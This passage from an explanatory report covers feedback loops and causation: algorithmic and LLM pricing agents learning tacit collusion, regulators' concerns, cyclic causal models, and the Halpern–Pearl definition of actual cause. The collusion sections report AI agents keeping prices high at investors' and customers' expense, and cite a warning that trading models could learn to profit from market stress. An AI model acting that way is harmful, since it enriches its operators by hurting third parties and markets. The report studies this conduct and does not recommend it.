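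These findings are compatible. The large sale is the best-supported explanation for the fall, since Aldrich and colleagues found it consistent with their more detailed data. But they and the regulators also cite the unsettled market that day, so the same sale on a calm day might have done little. Aldrich and colleagues add that any of millions of actions could have set off the fall.

Even the cause of the recovery is uncertain. The five-second pause may have broken the loop, but Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades had been arriving later and later, and that prices recovered just after the reporting system began to label those trades as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again.

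### Collusion without an agreement

Agents that respond to one another can also settle into a steady pattern that benefits all of them at other people's expense. Competitors who collude usually agree to keep prices high, but Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations in 2020 that simple pricing programs can learn to keep them high without communicating. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked whether trading programs can also learn to collude without communicating.

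A simplified version of their market shows why it is difficult. Two traders know that an asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8 and each earns 4 · 4 = 16. This is the competitive outcome, because neither can gain by changing only their own order. If each buys 3, the price rises by only 6 and each earns 3 · 6 = 18. But either trader could then earn 20.25 by buying 4.5 units instead, which would leave the other with 13.5.

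Dou and colleagues measure collusion with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the profit of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example, a profit of 17.5 gives Δ = 0.75.

Their traders use Q-learning. Each keeps a table of scores Q(s, x) for every order x it could place in every situation s. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each order, the trader updates one score:

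new Q(s, x) = 0.99 · old Q(s, x) + 0.01 · [profit + 0.95 · best Q in the next situation]

The trading agent usually places the order with the highest score, but it sometimes places a random one, which it does less often over time. It can learn about the other trader's orders only from the price. The rest of the market consists of noise traders, who buy and sell at random; investors who ignore news about the asset's value; and a market maker, who sets the price.

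#### Price triggers

When random trading is light and many investors ignore news, the price reveals whether anyone has traded aggressively. Under these conditions, the programs learn to place small orders after a moderate price move and large orders after an excessive one. The large orders cut both traders' profits for about two periods, which works as a punishment for whoever moved the price. Nobody programmed this rule. The pattern reinforces itself because small orders earn well after a moderate price move and also keep the next move moderate.

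With little random trading, Δ was about 0.75 on average, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues then used outside orders to disturb the price. The programs did not react to a tiny disturbance, but they reacted almost equally strongly to three larger ones, as expected if they were using a trigger. When the researchers stopped the programs from observing the last price, Δ fell to zero. This is good evidence that the loop through the price sustained the collusion.

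#### Learning errors

When random trading is heavy, the programs can infer little from the price and the trigger stops working. Profits still stay above the competitive level because of a flaw in how the programs learn. If a large order loses money through bad luck, its score drops and the program stops trying it, so the score stays too low. When good luck raises the score, the program repeats the order and the score returns to a realistic level. Luck affects large orders more, so the programs end up avoiding them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade aggressively for a period, it made a larger profit and the other did not react.

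The difference between price triggers and learning errors matters for attributing responsibility. With price triggers, each program's restraint depends on how the other responds, but with learning errors it comes from the program's own faulty scores, and each program profits from the other's mistakes.

Both kinds of collusion made prices less informative and markets less liquid. How much collusion harmed other investors depends on what they would have lost without it. In the simulation with light random trading, the two programs earned about 54 each, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Competing programs would also have made money from those investors, so if collusion raised profits by 10%, it accounts for only about 10 of the 108.

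### Pricing agents built on language models

A language model can set prices without first playing millions of rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents sold competing products. In each round, each agent set a price, then learned its rival's price and its own sales and profit. Given the experiment's costs and demand, competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.92.

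The researchers compared two sets of instructions. One stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profits. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting the competitor can increase sales. Neither included an instruction to collude, but the researchers report that such innocent-looking wording can substantially change market prices. A sentence in a prompt could therefore be a but-for cause of a higher price, even if the person who wrote it never thought about competitors. *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes 2025 research in which AI agents responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices and then returned to high prices, without communicating.

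These agents can also influence themselves. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), each agent writes a pricing plan and receives it in the next round, along with past prices. A plan to keep prices high can therefore persist through the agent's own text as well as through the competitor's behaviour. This is similar to how the chatbots stayed consistent with their own delusional replies.

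### Would simulated collusion survive in real markets?

Some critics object to the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The objection matters in law because competitors do not break competition rules merely by behaving alike. It does not affect the finding that profits rose. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results and accept that their learning-error cases may not count under the stricter definition in earlier work.

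A more serious objection is that the result depends on the learning set-up. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision per second during US stock-market hours, that would take between three and about 8,500 years, and real markets would change long before then. The main simulations also had only two informed traders. When there was little random trading, collusion weakened as the number of informed traders rose from four to nine.

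Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their programs in simulated markets before using them, so the programs need not learn during live trading. This answers the objection about time, but a program trained against simulated rivals would still have to collude with a different firm's program when the two met. The current version of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also cites work from 2026 in which pricing programs using newer methods reached high prices after much shorter training than Q-learning needs. These replies make collusion in real markets plausible but do not show how often it happens.

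### What regulators have found so far

*AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites the authority's proven 2016 case against two online poster sellers, who had explicitly agreed to collude and used software to carry out the agreement. It treats collusion that algorithms learn by themselves as a possibility that more powerful AI may make harder to detect.

The Bank of England has also focused on possible harms. In 2025 its Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn "that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and make such events more likely, according to *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, a report archived by News Sniffer. Such a model would resemble the recommender that converts Bob, because it would gain by changing the conditions that determine its reward. In 2026 Sarah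 Breeden, a deputy governor, said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Banking Exchange's report on her speech, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, also cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents, although many current uses are in lower-risk areas.

The Bank of England is running simulations of how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding, where many traders make the same move at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains why AI could make herding worse. Markets can work well despite individual traders' mistakes if those mistakes are independent, but agents that run the same model or learn from similar data may all make the same one. If a hundred firms use one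 model and all sell at once, replacing it at a single firm might change nothing, while replacing it at all of them could prevent the crash. The developer's design may therefore be a but-for cause of the crash even when no single firm's decision to use the model is.

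## Causal models that allow cycles

A structural causal model can unroll a feedback loop into dated variables. An equilibrium model instead keeps the cycle and describes the state in which the loop settles. The two-equation example of a user and a feed can be written either way. The user's preference p and the content's share of the feed r follow

p = 1 + 0.5·r
r = 1 + 0.8·p

As before, the user's own interest u and the platform's fixed boost v are both 1, the effect of exposure a is 0.5, and the strength of personalisation b is 0.8.

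### Unrolling the loop

Suppose that in each round the feed responds to the current preference, and the next preference then responds to that feed:

r(t) = 1 + 0.8·p(t)
p(t+1) = 1 + 0.5·r(t)

A new user starts with only her own interest, so p(1) = 1.

| Round | Preference p | Feed r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.92 |
| Limit | 2.50 | 3.00 |

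Each round multiplies the remaining distance to 2.5 by a·b, which is 0.4. The unrolled model is acyclic, so it always has exactly one solution.

Unrolling keeps the speed of the change and the path it takes. It can also represent an intervention that lasts for only one round. If the platform removes the content for one round after the loop has settled, the user's preference drops to 1 and then climbs back through 1.9 and 2.26, whereas it stays at 1 if the platform removes the content permanently. Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, make a similar distinction for processes in continuous time, where an intervention can change a variable's starting value, the equation for its rate of change, or both.

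The drawback is that the modeller must know the starting state and the length of a round, and that a model of a thousand rounds needs two thousand variables.

### Solving for the equilibrium

Without dates, the two equations have to hold together. Substituting the second into the first gives p = 1.5 + 0.4·p, so p = 2.5 and r = 3. In general,

p = (u + a·v) / (1 − a·b)

The denominator determines how much the loop amplifies a lasting change. If the user's own interest rises by 1, her preference rises by 1, then by another 0.4 as the feed adjusts, then by 0.16, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. A performatively stable model is an equilibrium of the slow loop in the same sense, since retraining returns the same model.

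Weinberger, in *Reintroducing Dynamics into Static Causal Models*, argues that undated variables describe the long run, after each variable has had time to respond to its causes. On this reading, p and r do not cause each other in the same instant, though the lack of dates may make it look that way. An equilibrium model would then always assume a time scale, even if nobody states it.

The equilibrium model leaves out how a loop reaches equilibrium and how long that takes. A loop that settles within an hour can have the same equations as one that takes ten years, and a user who deletes the app after two rounds never reaches the equilibrium value of 2.5. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026), a doctoral thesis on causality and dynamical systems, gives the example of a government that fixes the number of births per year. After about 110 years, if nothing else changed, the country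 would have equally many people of every age. But a government choosing this policy would care more about the workforce and pensions in the decades before that.

The equilibrium values alone also do not determine the model. For example, p = 2.5 and r = 3 could arise from u = 1 and a = 0.5, or from u = 2.5 and a = 0, in which case the feed has no influence on the user and only responds to an interest the user had from the start. Telling these cases apart requires an intervention or a record of how the loop reached equilibrium.

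### Three meanings of "without the platform"

Once the coefficients are known, the model can answer but-for questions, provided that the question names a baseline. "Without the platform" could refer to at least three:

| Baseline | Change to the model | r | p | Difference from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | Set r = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| No fixed boost | Set v = 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| No personalisation | Set b = 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

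All three comparisons are reasonable. The first suits a complaint about the whole service, the second a complaint that the platform pushes this content on everyone, and the third a complaint that the feed adapts to each user. The platform raised the user's preference in every comparison, but the largest increase was almost twice the smallest.

The "no feed" baseline also assumes that nothing replaces the feed. If the user had instead used a rival app that gave her r = 2, her preference would have been 2, and the platform's effect would shrink to 0.5.

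The separate effects of the boost and personalisation also don't add up to their combined effect. If both are removed, r becomes zero and p falls by 1.5, but the effects of removing each one alone sum to 1.83. Personalisation amplifies the effect of the boost, so each separate figure includes the part of the effect that needs both. Any division of the result between user and platform has to account for the same kind of overlap.

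### Solutions that the loop never reaches

Now suppose exposure affects this user three times as strongly, so a = 1.5. The equations still have exactly one solution, p = −12.5 and r = −9. But the unrolled model, starting from p = 1, gives 3.7, 6.94 and 10.83, because each round multiplies the distance from −12.5 by a·b, which is now 1.2. A user who started at exactly −12.5 would stay there, but after even a tiny disturbance she would move further away each round.

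Using this solution in a but-for test gives absurd results. According to the formula, removing the fixed boost raises the preference from −12.5 to −5, so the boost seems to have made the user less keen. In the unrolled model, removing the boost slows the growth of her preference, as expected. If personalisation is removed instead of the boost, her preference settles at an equilibrium of 2.5. With personalisation it never settles, so the measured effect of personalisation is larger the longer the measurement period.

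With a = 1.25, a·b = 1 and the equations reduce to p = 2.25 + p, which has no solution. The user's preference rises by 2.25 every round. If she also has an aversion to the content, with u = −1.25, the equations reduce to p = p, so every value is a solution and her preference stays where it starts.

A loop can also have several equilibria. Suppose that p = 1 + 0.5·r as before, but the feed has only two settings: r = 1 while p is below 2, and r = 4 once p reaches 2. Both p = 1.5 and p = 3 solve the equations, and both are attractors. A new user with p = 1 settles at 1.5. If the platform then runs a promotion that sets r to 4 for a single round, her preference jumps to 3 and stays there after the promotion ends.

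The equilibrium equations can't show whether the promotion was a but-for cause of her present preference, because they hold at both values. The unrolled model shows that it was, since without the promotion she would have stayed at 1.5. The experiments on X found a similar asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and off, but there the accounts people had followed in the meantime are a more likely explanation than a threshold in the feed.

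Bongers and colleagues give an example without a threshold. With one of its terms set to 0.25, the equations are x = y − y² + 0.25 and y = x, and their solutions are 0.5 and −0.5. Repeated updating from 0 gives values that approach the solution 0.5 (0.25, 0.44, 0.50). Starting from −0.6, the values fall without limit. Only 0.5 is an attractor, and the equations alone do not show this.

### When cyclic models are well behaved

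A cyclic causal model is solvable if its equations have at least one solution, and uniquely solvable if they have exactly one. Bongers and colleagues also apply these terms to parts of a model. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a group of variables if the group's own equations determine its values when all other variables are held fixed.

The parts matter because an intervention that fixes some variables removes their equations and leaves the rest to be solved. One of the examples by Bongers and colleagues shows how a model with three variables can lose its solution in this way. With numbers filled in and the variables renamed to suit a feed, it reads:

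p = r
r = p + m
m = 4 − p

Here m is a correction that a moderation rule applies to the feed. It adds content when the user's preference is below 4 and removes content when it is above 4. The only solution is p = 4, r = 4 and m = 0. Suppose an engineer freezes the correction to find out what it does. If she freezes it at 1, r must equal both p and p + 1, so the equations have no solution, and the preference rises by 1 every round. If she freezes it at 0, any value of p is a solution as long as r equals it. Neither case has a single new equilibrium to compare with the old one. Fixing r as well would restore a unique solution.

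*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) defines a class of models, called simple, that avoid this problem. A model is simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every group of its variables. It therefore has exactly one solution before any intervention and after every intervention that fixes some of the variables. All acyclic models are simple, and so are some cyclic ones. According to *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020), simple models keep many of the attractions of acyclic ones, including that they imply a single probability distribution over the variables and that the arrows in their graphs have an intuitive causal meaning.

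The model of the user and the feed is simple whenever a·b differs from 1, because the first equation determines p given r, the second determines r given p, and the two together have one solution. The model is also simple when a = 1.5 and the solution is −12.5. Simplicity guarantees that the equations have a solution, but not that the loop reaches it.

### Deriving an equilibrium model from rates of change

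To find out whether a loop reaches its solution, one has to know how it moves. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start from that side. A differential equation gives the rate at which a variable changes, and they show how to turn a set of these into a structural causal model. For the user and the feed, the steps are:

1. Write an equation for each variable's rate of change. If preference and feed both adjust gradually, p changes at the rate 1 + 0.5·r − p, and r at the rate 1 + 0.8·p − r.
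2. Set both rates to zero, since nothing changes at an equilibrium. This gives 0 = 1 + 0.5·r − p and 0 = 1 + 0.8·p − r.
3. Label each equation with the variable whose rate it described.
4. Solve each equation for its own variable, which gives back p = 1 + 0.5·r and r = 1 + 0.8·p.

The labels are needed to show which variable each equation causally determines, because either equation in step 2 could be solved algebraically for either variable. Removing the feed means replacing the equation labelled r with r = 0 and keeping the other, which gives p = 1. Replacing the other equation instead would incorrectly give p = −1.25.

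Mooij and colleagues point out that different processes can lead to the same structural model. These processes can also differ in whether they settle. For example, a user might tire of what she sees, so that p = 3.7 − 1.5·r, while r = 1 + 0.8·p as before. The equilibrium is p = 1 and r = 1.8. If the user and the feed take turns and each responds fully, p goes from 2 to −0.2 and then to 2.44, and the swings keep growing. If both adjust gradually, as in step 1, p settles at 1.

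For this reason Mooij and colleagues rely on stability as well as solvability. They call a system stable if it has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting state. It is stable under an intervention if the same is true of the altered system. Weights joined by springs and slowed by friction are stable in both senses. The model is cyclic because neighbouring weights pull on each other, but if someone holds one weight in a new position, the others come to rest in new positions too. A standard model of rabbits and wolves is not stable, because the two populations circle around an equilibrium without ever reaching it. The loop with a = 1.5 is not stable either.

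*From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Bongers and Mooij, 2018) extends the method to systems with random elements and more than one equilibrium. Every equilibrium that such a system reaches is a solution of the corresponding structural model, but a solution need not be an equilibrium that the system reaches. The paper simulates a chemical reaction whose structural equations have many solutions for the final amounts of an enzyme and the substance it acts on. Only the initial amounts determine which solution applies.

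### Intervening and waiting

There are two ways to work out the long-run effect of an intervention. The first is to intervene on the dynamical system and wait until it settles again. The second is to let the system settle first, write down its equilibrium model, and intervene on that model. The second way is much easier, and the table of three baselines uses it.

The two ways give the same result for the user and the feed. If the platform drops the fixed boost when p is 2.5, preference falls to 2, 1.8 and 1.72 over the next three rounds and approaches 1.67, the value in the table. Mooij and colleagues prove that the results agree whenever the system is stable both with and without the intervention, and each variable settles when the variables that influence it are held fixed.

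#### A bathtub that reverses the arrows

Even a bathtub can fail the last condition, as in an example Weinberger takes from Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon. Water runs in at a constant rate. The water's depth determines the pressure at the bottom, and the pressure and the size of the drain determine how fast the water runs out. If the inflow is 10, the drain size is 2, the pressure equals the depth, and the outflow equals drain size times pressure, the water settles at a depth of 5.

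At equilibrium the outflow must equal the inflow, so when we solve the equilibrium equations in order, the inflow determines the outflow. The outflow and the drain size then determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth. If we read this order as a causal order, depth is an effect of pressure and influences nothing. Holding the depth at 2.5 should then leave everything else unchanged, but in a real bathtub it would halve both the pressure and the outflow.

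The trouble comes from the equation for depth. The depth's rate of change is inflow minus outflow, so setting the rate to zero leaves an equation that does not contain depth and cannot be solved for it. Mooij and colleagues' condition excludes this case. If a pump held the outflow at 8, the depth would never settle, and the bath would overflow.

The reversed order is still useful for some questions. It correctly implies that a wider drain lowers the water but does not change the long-run outflow. Weinberger also cites simulations in which an analyst who sampled the system at long intervals would infer this order. The analyst's arrows could therefore point the wrong way for the intervention she has in mind.

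#### Breaking a stabilising loop

Many systems are stable only because of a loop in which an effect counteracts its cause. An intervention that holds one of the variables fixed can break that loop. Beretta gives the example of a relief valve on a pressurised tank. If the valve is shut off, the pressure keeps building until the tank bursts, rather than settling at a slightly higher level.

Beretta's numerical example is a pole balanced on a cart whose movements keep the pole upright. In his equations, locking the cart in place makes any tilt grow by about 41% per step, and the pole falls. The result depends on which variable is held and how firmly. Fixing the pole instead leaves the system stable, and so does a weak pull on the cart towards a set position, but a strong pull does not. Beretta shows for linear models that no such intervention can destabilise a stable system if the influences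 between different variables form no loops.

The but-for test asks what would have happened without some part of a system, and it assumes that the rest would still have settled into a stable state. That assumption can fail when the missing part is what kept the system stable. For example, traders who buy whenever the price falls may keep a market near its equilibrium. A model of the market without them may have no equilibrium, or only one that prices would never reach.

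#### Loops that never come to rest

News, moods and chance keep disturbing real feeds and markets, so at best they settle into a stable pattern of variation. Beretta shows that, in linear models with continual random shocks, intervening and letting the system settle can still be done in either order with the same result, as long as the intervention does not destabilise the system. But the equilibrium model has to describe sums over long periods, not the values at one moment.

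Measurements taken at a single time can miss a real cause. Suppose the amount of cooking content in a feed varies at random from day to day and affects only the next day's mood. A survey that compared feed and mood on the same day would find no link between them. The link would appear over a longer period, because a month with more cooking content would also include more of its effects on mood.

These results do not yet cover most recommenders. A feed cannot devote more than 100% of its space to one topic, so its response to preference cannot be linear throughout. The thesis lists nonlinear systems with loops and continual shocks as unsolved, whether they change in steps or continuously.

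Beretta's approach also assumes that the equations stay the same while the loop settles. A platform that adjusts its ranking every few weeks keeps changing v and b. If users respond more slowly than that, their preferences keep moving towards an equilibrium that has already shifted.

### What unrolling leaves open

One could argue that all these difficulties are artificial, because the unrolled model describes what really happens and the cyclic model is only shorthand for it. Weinberger would agree with much of this. Unrolling gives a single answer even where the equilibrium model has none or several, so it is the better choice for a loop with a = 1.5 or a two-setting feed.

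Mooij and colleagues give two reasons why time order is not enough. First, an earlier event and a later one may share a common cause. This problem arose with the chat logs of delusional users, even though the order of the messages was known. Second, some causal questions are about equilibria. For example, someone might ask how a permanent change to a feed would alter people's settled preferences, rather than their preferences at a particular time.

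Unrolling also needs data at the right time scale. Bongers and Mooij note that sufficiently detailed time series are often costly or impossible to obtain. A feed can change within 200 videos, while surveys of preferences come weeks apart. The loop may run many times between two surveys, so the survey data show p and r moving together, and a causal model of those data again has a cycle.

Missing variables cause trouble even when the timing is right. Suppose a researcher records the user's preference in every round but has no access to the feed. She will find that

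p(t+1) = 1.5 + 0.4·p(t)

This fits u = 1, v = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, but it fits u = 0.7, v = 1, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 equally well. Without a feed, the user's preference would be 1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. More records of her preference could not show which case is right.

Even with perfect data, someone has to choose the baseline, and unrolling adds options because an intervention then needs a starting date. In round 4 the user's preference is 2.40. It would have been 1.62 if the platform had never applied the fixed boost, and 1.90 if the platform had dropped it from round 3 onward. The boost therefore added 0.78 or 0.50 to her preference, depending on the baseline. The first figure suits a complaint about the platform's conduct since she joined, and the second suits a complaint that it kept promoting the content after it should have stopped.

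## Finding the actual causes of an outcome inside a loop

Comparing baselines shows how much a feed changed a user's preference, but judging responsibility often requires knowing whether one recommendation or one click was an actual cause of a particular outcome. The but-for test misses an actual cause whenever something else would have produced the same outcome. The most influential attempt to do better is a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Researchers have not agreed on a universal definition, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some have stopped looking for one and argue for a pluralist approach.

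### The Halpern–Pearl definition

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2000) describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would burn down the whole forest, so neither arsonist passes the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl therefore apply the test under a contingency, which means first setting some other variables to chosen values. For example, if the second arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would have depended on the first.

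Let [Y ← y]φ mean that φ is true after an intervention sets Y to y, and let ¬φ mean that φ is false. In the 2005 version of the paper, X = x is an actual cause of the outcome φ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
2. There is a way to divide the model's variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that
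   - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ, and
   - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.
3. X is minimal. If X stands for several variables, no smaller selection of them meets the first two conditions.

Clause (a) is the but-for test under the contingency w′. Clause (b) checks that the contingency does not prevent the outcome by itself. φ must stay true as long as X keeps its actual value, even if only part of the contingency comes about. For the first arsonist, W is the second arsonist's match and w′ is "not dropped". Without either match there is no fire, so (a) holds. If the first arsonist drops a match, the forest burns whatever the second does, so (b) holds. The first arsonist is therefore an actual cause, and by symmetry so is the second.

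The definition also covers the ten trading programs that each sell 100 contracts to buyers who will take only 700 in total. No single program is a but-for cause of the collapse. But if two programs had stayed out, the other eight would still have sold 800, and removing any one of those eight would have prevented the collapse. Each program is therefore an actual cause under that contingency.

The word "every" in clause (b) keeps the definition from counting some non-causes as causes. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner with his own gun. Under the contingency that B shoots and C does not, the prisoner's death depends on A's loading the gun. An earlier version of the definition therefore made the loading a cause of the death, which is clearly wrong. The 2005 version avoids this because (b) must also hold when only half of the contingency is in place. If neither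 B nor C shoots, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is not a cause.

Ten years later, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified the second condition. A contingency may now only freeze variables at their actual values, which makes clause (b) unnecessary. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. If we freeze the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause and his is not. In the same way, a feed can be an actual cause of a preference even if a rival app would have supplied the same videos, because the rival app did not show them. This version gives a different answer for the arsonists, counting only the two matches together as a cause and each match as part of it.

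### The extension to cyclic models

All of this assumes an acyclic model. Halpern and Pearl thought the restriction a mild one, because it is always possible to date the events in a story. In an appendix they nevertheless sketch a definition for cyclic models, whose equations may have several solutions or none. It differs from the 2005 definition in three ways:

- The analyst must supply the actual values of all variables, since the equations may not determine them.
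- Clause (a) becomes ⟨X ← x′, W ← w′⟩¬φ, where the angle brackets mean "in at least one solution". The outcome has to disappear in some solution after the intervention.
- Clause (b) becomes [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where the square brackets now mean "in every solution". The outcome has to persist in all solutions while the cause keeps its actual value.

Halpern and Pearl call this the most natural generalisation but admit that "we have not examined examples to verify that this definition gives the expected result". Part of their reason is that the standard examples fit acyclic models better. The topic has stayed marginal since. Halpern's 2016 book, *Actual Causality*, covers cyclic models in a section of about two pages, and his 2015 article leaves them out.

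The new clause (b) causes a problem even without a loop, because it changes all of W at once and omits the check on parts of the contingency. An acyclic model is a special case of a cyclic one, so under this definition A's loading of the unused gun is again a cause of the prisoner's death. The clause looks like a leftover from the earlier version, and restoring the check would be easy.

### Two variables that cause each other

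The smallest loop has two variables and two equations:

P = R
R = P

Let P be 1 if a user prefers cooking videos and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if her feed shows them and 0 otherwise. Suppose both are 1.

Taking W to be empty shows that P = 1 is an actual cause of R = 1. Setting P to 0 removes the first equation, and the second gives R = 0, so (a) holds. Setting P to 1 gives R = 1, so (b) holds. Swapping P and R in this argument shows that R = 1 is also an actual cause of P = 1. Each is therefore a cause of the other, which cannot happen with but-for causes in an acyclic model.

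This is a reasonable explanation of what keeps the loop going, since the user's preference and the feed sustain each other. But it leaves out what started the loop. She may have been a keen cook before she joined, or the platform may have promoted cooking to everyone in her first week. The equations and the present values are the same in both histories. The equations would also hold if P and R were both 0, and nothing in the model explains why the loop settled at 1.

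Clause (b) requires the outcome to hold in every solution because that other solution exists. Suppose we add a variable for the weather, which affects nothing. Changing the weather leaves two solutions, and P is 0 in one of them, so the weather passes clause (a). It fails clause (b) because P can also be 0 with the actual weather.

Clause (a) is lenient in a way that can matter for a platform. Suppose a promotion S is running, and the feed shows cooking if the user prefers it or if the promotion is on:

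P = R
R = 1 if P = 1 or S = 1, and otherwise 0

When the promotion runs (S = 1), the only solution is P = R = 1. When it does not (S = 0), P and R can both be 0 or both be 1, so the but-for test gives no answer. Under the cyclic definition, the promotion is an actual cause because the preference is absent in one of those two solutions. That is right if the baseline is that the promotion never ran, but wrong if the baseline is that it stops today, since the loop would then stay at 1. The cyclic definition does not distinguish the two baselines.

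### The same loop with dates

Unrolling separates the two histories. If the user's interest came first, the model is

P(0) = 1
R(t) = P(t)
P(t+1) = R(t)

and the events form a chain: P(0), R(0), P(1), R(1), P(2) and so on, all equal to 1. Setting any link to 0 turns every later link to 0 and leaves the earlier ones at 1. Each event is therefore a but-for cause of everything after it and of nothing before it. If a promotion came first, the chain starts with R(0) = 1 instead.

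Halpern proved that every but-for cause is also an actual cause under all three versions of the definition, so the choice between them makes no difference here. For the outcome R(2) = 1, the causes are P(0), R(0), P(1), R(1) and P(2). Three of these belong to the user and two to the feed, but the count doesn't measure either one's share, because a model with shorter rounds would have more links. The first event has no special status, because the outcome would also not have occurred if the feed had stopped following the user's preference in round 1.

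A complaint about a feed is rarely about every link in the loop, so someone still has to explain why one link matters more than the others.

### Interventions that leave no solution

The phrase "in every solution" creates another flaw in the cyclic definition. If there are no solutions, any statement about all of them counts as true, so clause (b) can hold without anything being tested.

Suppose a platform normally shows cooking videos to everyone, so R = 1, and the user's preference follows the feed, so P = R. The platform also has an emergency rule with a setting K. If the rule were on with K = 0, the feed would show no cooking, so R = 0. If it were on with K = 1, the feed would do the opposite of what the user prefers, so R = 1 − P. K is actually set to 1, but the rule is off, so the setting has no effect.

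Is K = 1 an actual cause of the user's preference, P = 1? Take the contingency that the rule is on:

- For clause (a), set K to 0. The feed shows no cooking, so P = 0 and the clause holds.
- For clause (b), keep K at 1. The equations are now P = R and R = 1 − P, which would require P to equal 1 − P. P is either 0 or 1, so there is no solution, and the clause holds vacuously.
- Clause (b) also covers cases where P or R goes back to its actual value of 1. P is 1 in all of those, so the clause holds there as well.

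A setting that does nothing, in a rule that is inactive, is therefore a cause of what the user likes. Restoring the check on parts of the contingency would not help, because P is 1, as required, when the rule is off. An obvious repair is to require that at least one solution exist.

The problem does not arise in the unrolled model. Any contingency that makes K matter has to switch the rule on in the last round before the outcome. With K = 1, switching the rule on in that round alone changes the preference from 1 to 0, so clause (b) fails and K is not a cause.

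### Running the equations step by step

Two newer approaches accept cycles as they are. One runs the equations in steps, and the other looks for causes in endless runs of a system. Newer definitions for sequential decisions and for models with chance require the loop to be unrolled first, and another, by Halpern and Rafael Pass, does not use equations.

*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) treats a set of equations as a rule for getting from one moment to the next. The analyst supplies starting values, and at each later step every variable takes the value its equation gives when applied to the previous step's values. The resulting sequence is unique even if the equations contain cycles. An intervention must specify when it happens, as in any model unrolled over time. The paper's example is a medicine that works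 only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days.

When we apply the method to P = R and R = P, the two variables unexpectedly alternate. If both start at 0 and we set P to 1 at step 0 only, then at step 1 the feed (R) has copied the user's earlier preference and the user's preference (P) has copied the earlier feed, so P = 0 and R = 1. The values swap again at every later step. Modelling a preference that lasts requires a different equation, such as one that sets P to 1 if either P or R was 1 a step earlier. Both variables are then 1 from step 1 onwards.

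The cyclic model hid this assumption about how long a preference lasts. The step-by-step method still in effect unrolls the loop, but the analyst writes each equation only once, and running the model assigns the time steps. The method's logic can express counterfactuals such as "if the feed had not shown cooking at step 3, the preference would have disappeared for good", which a but-for test can then use.

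### Causes on endless runs

Many systems have no natural last round, and the outcome of interest may be a pattern, such as a feed that keeps returning to the same topic. Temporal causality is an approach to finding the causes of such patterns. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) develops it from a proposal by Coenen and colleagues. The approach represents the system as a machine with finitely many states that receives inputs from its environment and produces outputs. The machine can pass through the same states repeatedly, so the analyst does not have to unroll it into separate rounds.

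Causes and effects are properties of a whole run. A property of the inputs is a cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

1. The actual run has both the property and the effect.
2. The runs most similar to the actual one that lack the property also lack the effect.
3. No narrower property meets the first two conditions.

In one example, a machine receives the input x at every step and outputs e, which would have appeared if x had occurred even once. The cause of e appearing at some point is that x occurs at some point. "x occurs at every step" is too narrow to be the cause, because a run that drops x once is very similar to the actual run and still produces e. No single occurrence of x is a cause by itself, since any of the others would have been enough.

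*Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) gives an example that more closely resembles a feed that keeps recommending one topic. A machine receives an input at each of the first two steps and none afterwards, yet an output recurs forever. The two inputs together are the cause, because removing either one prevents the output. If the inputs are clicks on cooking videos and the output is a cooking recommendation, two early clicks caused an endless series of recommendations, which the cyclic model of P and R cannot express.

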